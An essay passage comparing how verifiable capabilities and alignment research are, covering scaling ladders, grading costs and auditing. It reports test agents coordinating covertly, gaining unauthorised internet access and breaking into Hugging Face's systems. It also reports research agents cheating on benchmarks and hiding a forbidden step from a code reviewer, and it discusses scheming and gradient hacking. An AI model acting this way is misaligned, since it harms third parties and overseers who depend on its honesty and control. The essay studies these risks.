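The objection relies more heavily on the idea that only a frontier run can settle whether an improvement survives at that scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers may learn little about frontier models from experiments that use little compute, but they can already extrapolate from very small models and may get better at it. Even if only a frontier run can settle the question, a developer needs much less certainty to choose what to try next.

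Suppose a developer has 100 ideas whose true values at frontier scale are normally distributed around zero, and scores on a small test have a correlation of 0.5 with those values. The idea with the best score would be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if the test were perfect, and would have about a 92% chance of helping at frontier scale. The developer would therefore get half the benefit of a perfect test from one that explains only a quarter of the variation in value. The developer could then run a scaling ladder for the few ideas with the best scores.

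Carlsmith calls research conceptual when no experiment can help evaluate it before people need the evaluation. A ladder provides experimental evidence before the developer has to commit to the large run. In Carlsmith's terms, the cost of scale therefore moves pretraining research from number-go-up towards normal science, but does not make it conceptual.

Some capabilities research avoids the problem because developers can test the improvement directly on their best existing model. This is true of scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps) and of many changes to the training that follows pretraining, although a long reinforcement learning run can itself be expensive. Forethought lists scaffolding among the improvements that researchers could favour if compute for experiments ran short. The objection therefore applies mostly to new architectures, optimizers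 and pretraining data.

Deciding which changes deserve a larger run is a fuzzy task, and Douglas described doing it partly by intuition. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that humans judge badly. They have alignment research in mind, but a pretraining team also has to steer its research, and it can't do that from a small model's benchmark score alone.

### An expensive answer and a missing one

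Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, distinguishes how directly a test measures what people care about from how safe the test is to run. The objection treats these as the same property. A new drug can be tested directly by giving it to a patient, who may die if it fails, or safely in a petri dish, where the result may not hold for the human body.

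Griffin illustrates the trade-off in capabilities with three ways to train an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company by any legal means. Each step measures earning ability more directly but risks more money and legal trouble. Even at the last step, a reckless developer might survive several failures and learn from them. A research idea is also hard to judge by itself, but its effects eventually show up in benchmark results.

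The most direct test of alignment would be impossible to complete, because nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence after it had been deployed and caused a catastrophe. The safer tests are all indirect, and Griffin doubts some of them because an AI researcher rewarded for work that looks good to human evaluators may learn to produce work that only looks good.

By contrast, a developer whose frontier run fails usually loses money but learns from the failure. The objection shows that feedback on pretraining ideas is expensive and therefore rare. Griffin already allows for this in a footnote, noting that the rarity of feedback seems to affect the two fields more equally than the danger of obtaining it does.

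A finished model's score, like Kimi's efficiency figure for K3, reflects many changes at once, so a useless change could pass from one generation of models to the next unnoticed. Griffin's claim that ideas eventually show up in benchmarks is too optimistic in this respect. A clear answer about each change is available but expensive, and developers have good reasons not to pay for it.

The answer is also no more reliable than the measurement, as MiniMax's trouble with multi-hop reasoning shows. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* mentions Llama 4's results on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, as another case of a metric that made a model look better than it was. More compute would not have helped in either case if the developer had kept relying on the same metric.

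Yet people found both problems, and MiniMax changed its design. Bowkis and colleagues say this kind of correction is why science progresses despite poor individual judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiment and a better theory led them to drop it. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues argue, people cannot count on it, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

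Capabilities tests are not always safe, though. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents attempt tests of cybersecurity ability, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As AI systems improve, more capabilities tests may carry such risks, which would weaken the contrast with alignment. For now, the contrast holds for most pretraining research, where testing means measuring loss and running benchmarks.

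### Alignment methods have to scale too

The objection counts the uncertainty of scaling up against capabilities research but not against alignment research, even though alignment researchers also develop most of their methods on smaller or weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably test alignment solutions only on models weaker than humans, and that these solutions may stop working beyond that level. Anthropic had mixed results in its two studies when it moved methods from small models to larger ones.

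Some alignment research could become as expensive as any work on architectures. Carlsmith considers the possibility that ordinary pretraining produces scheming models, which covertly pursue their own goals. If it does, researchers would have to try different forms of pretraining, and those experiments would soon need a lot of compute. A scaling ladder up to 10^25 FLOP would cost an alignment team the same $28 million as any other team.

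Scale would leave the gap unchanged if it made both fields equally harder to check. Its effects are probably unequal, but some narrow the gap and others widen it. Many alignment methods change a model after pretraining, so a team inside a company can test them on the frontier model itself, as Anthropic did with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Checking these methods therefore costs less than checking a new attention design.

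Unlike loss, however, misalignment may not mean the same thing at every model size. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable models to have more ways of misbehaving, such as gradient hacking, in which a model would manipulate its own training. A weak model cannot do this, so a method's success on weak models is no evidence that it prevents gradient hacking. An alignment team may therefore have to anticipate a kind of failure that is absent from all its data, whereas a pretraining team has to extrapolate a curve.

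How serious this is depends partly on how smoothly AI systems improve. In a reply to Griffin's note, one reader wrote that progress has been fast but continuous, with small steps between models, and found this reassuring. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, alignment research has something like its own scaling ladder. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, in which humans and each generation of AI systems that do research gather evidence that the next generation is safe.

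A wrong forecast of loss becomes obvious when the larger model finishes training, but a wrong verdict on safety may go unnoticed, in which case the misaligned model helps to judge its successor. If each verdict had an independent 95% chance of being right and nobody caught any errors, the chance of ten correct verdicts in a row would be about 60%.

### What developers and outsiders can check

Calling something "verifiable" leaves open who does the verifying. The answer changes the force of the objection more than any of its premises do.

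| Claim | Developer of a frontier model | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| A change improves a small model | Can test it within hours | Can test it within hours |
| The same change improves a frontier model | Can run a ladder or, for billions, a paired comparison | Has to infer it from small tests and company reports |
| A finished model is more capable than the last one | Can run benchmarks | Can run benchmarks after release |
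| An alignment method reduces measured misbehaviour in a frontier model | Can compare versions with and without it | Can usually test only the released version |
| A model far more capable than its overseers will not cause a catastrophe | Has no safe direct test | Has no safe direct test |

For outsiders, the objection is largely right about pretraining. A university group that reads about a 1.4× speedup can repeat the experiment at 1.2 billion parameters, but it cannot test for itself whether the speedup survives at 10^27 FLOP. It would have to rely on the developer's report, and the developer may not have published one.

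Part of that problem comes from secrecy, which is easier to remedy than a lack of chips. An auditor who could inspect a company's records of its scaling ladders would learn most of what the ladders showed without paying to repeat them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report on their AI research to officials and independent auditors. The reports would cover, among other things, how far compute limits progress. Chan and colleagues note that much of this information exists only inside the companies, which is also why Whitfill and Wu had to guess at companies' research compute.

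Disclosure would help less with alignment. Outsiders could usefully learn which tests a company had run and how the models had behaved, but the company cannot disclose the result of a test that nobody can run. In another reply to Griffin, a reader argues that officials and company heads may be unable to follow the evidence for an alignment solution even when they have it, and compares them to the US Army officers who had to accept physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

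### Training AI researchers on cheap feedback

The verifiability gap matters most to people who want to automate research. Carlsmith argues that evaluation helps because developers can train an AI system directly on the evaluation, or keep adjusting the system until its results improve. Both take many evaluations, so the cost of each one matters far more to them than to a developer with one idea to check.

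Suppose a company wants to train an AI researcher with reinforcement learning and needs to grade 10,000 research attempts. The 10,000 figure is illustrative, and the costs per run come from the earlier estimates at $3 per chip-hour.

| Training run used to grade each attempt | Cost of one | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | under $3 | under $30,000 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | $384 | $3.8 million |
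| 10^23 FLOP | $250,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | $2.5 billion | $25 trillion |

Grading every attempt at 10^23 FLOP would cost as much as a frontier run, and grading at frontier scale is infeasible. Companies that train AI systems to do research by grading their attempts will therefore have to reward them mostly for results on small models. Chan and colleagues write that AI agents can rapidly test changes and see which ones speed up their own progress, which would require large-scale tests like these to be rapid.

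An AI researcher trained on such rewards would get good at finding whatever improves small models. Some of that skill would carry over to larger models, but some might consist of tricks that exploit a small model's weaknesses or a noisy score. Bowkis and colleagues make the equivalent point about alignment, that training an AI system to satisfy human reviewers tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Training on small tests would similarly leave the failures that appear only at scale.

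Chen and colleagues show how this looks in practice, although they used the scores to select methods, not to train the agents. About 38 of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored (2.4%) contained cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The team excluded the cases it caught. It also warns that its headline scores are biased upwards because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts at a problem.

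Even on alignment problems, a cheap score was enough feedback for the agents to make a lot of progress. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven failures that had them, and took about six hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

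A company that trains AI researchers for capabilities work can limit the damage from small tests. It could grade one attempt in a hundred at 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $25 million for the 10,000 attempts above, or reward improvements whose advantage holds across several model sizes. Every large model it trains also shows how well the small tests predicted the outcome. In the example with 100 ideas, the developer knew that the correlation was 0.5. A real developer can estimate it from past runs and stop trusting a test whose predictions keep failing.

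Alignment researchers can do the same for misbehaviour that they can measure in current frontier models, but not for the behaviour of systems beyond human ability, because they have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Running more small tests would not show how well those tests predict such behaviour. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that researchers might get round this by training AI systems in good research habits, such as checking their work and questioning their assumptions, and relying on those habits to carry over to areas that are hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues also consider relying on this kind of generalisation, but they object that nobody can confirm it has worked without some way to evaluate the hard task itself.

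### What each side has to concede

Defenders of the verifiability gap overstate it by treating loss on internet text as typical of capabilities research. Loss is easy to measure for a given model, but the value of a new technique at frontier scale is a prediction until someone pays to test it. Defenders also tend to compare the easiest capabilities tasks with the hardest alignment tasks. But it is easier to check whether an alignment method makes a 2-billion-parameter model less sycophantic on a set of benchmarks than whether a new kind of attention will help at 10^27 FLOP.

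People who raise the objection have to accept that the high cost of checking capability claims at frontier scale is temporary. If chips keep improving, many more organisations will eventually be able to check claims about today's frontier, as the largest companies already can at GPT-4's scale. But waiting does not make it any safer to find out by experiment whether a superintelligence is misaligned.

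The argument that the cost of scale narrows the verifiability gap is weakest for the companies that are automating AI research, which matter most to the original claim. Outsiders have the most trouble checking capabilities ideas, but these companies own the chips, keep the records of past scaling ladders and see how every large run turns out. The cost of scale will slow them down and lead them into some expensive mistakes, but it gives them little reason to expect alignment research to be as easy to automate as capabilities research.
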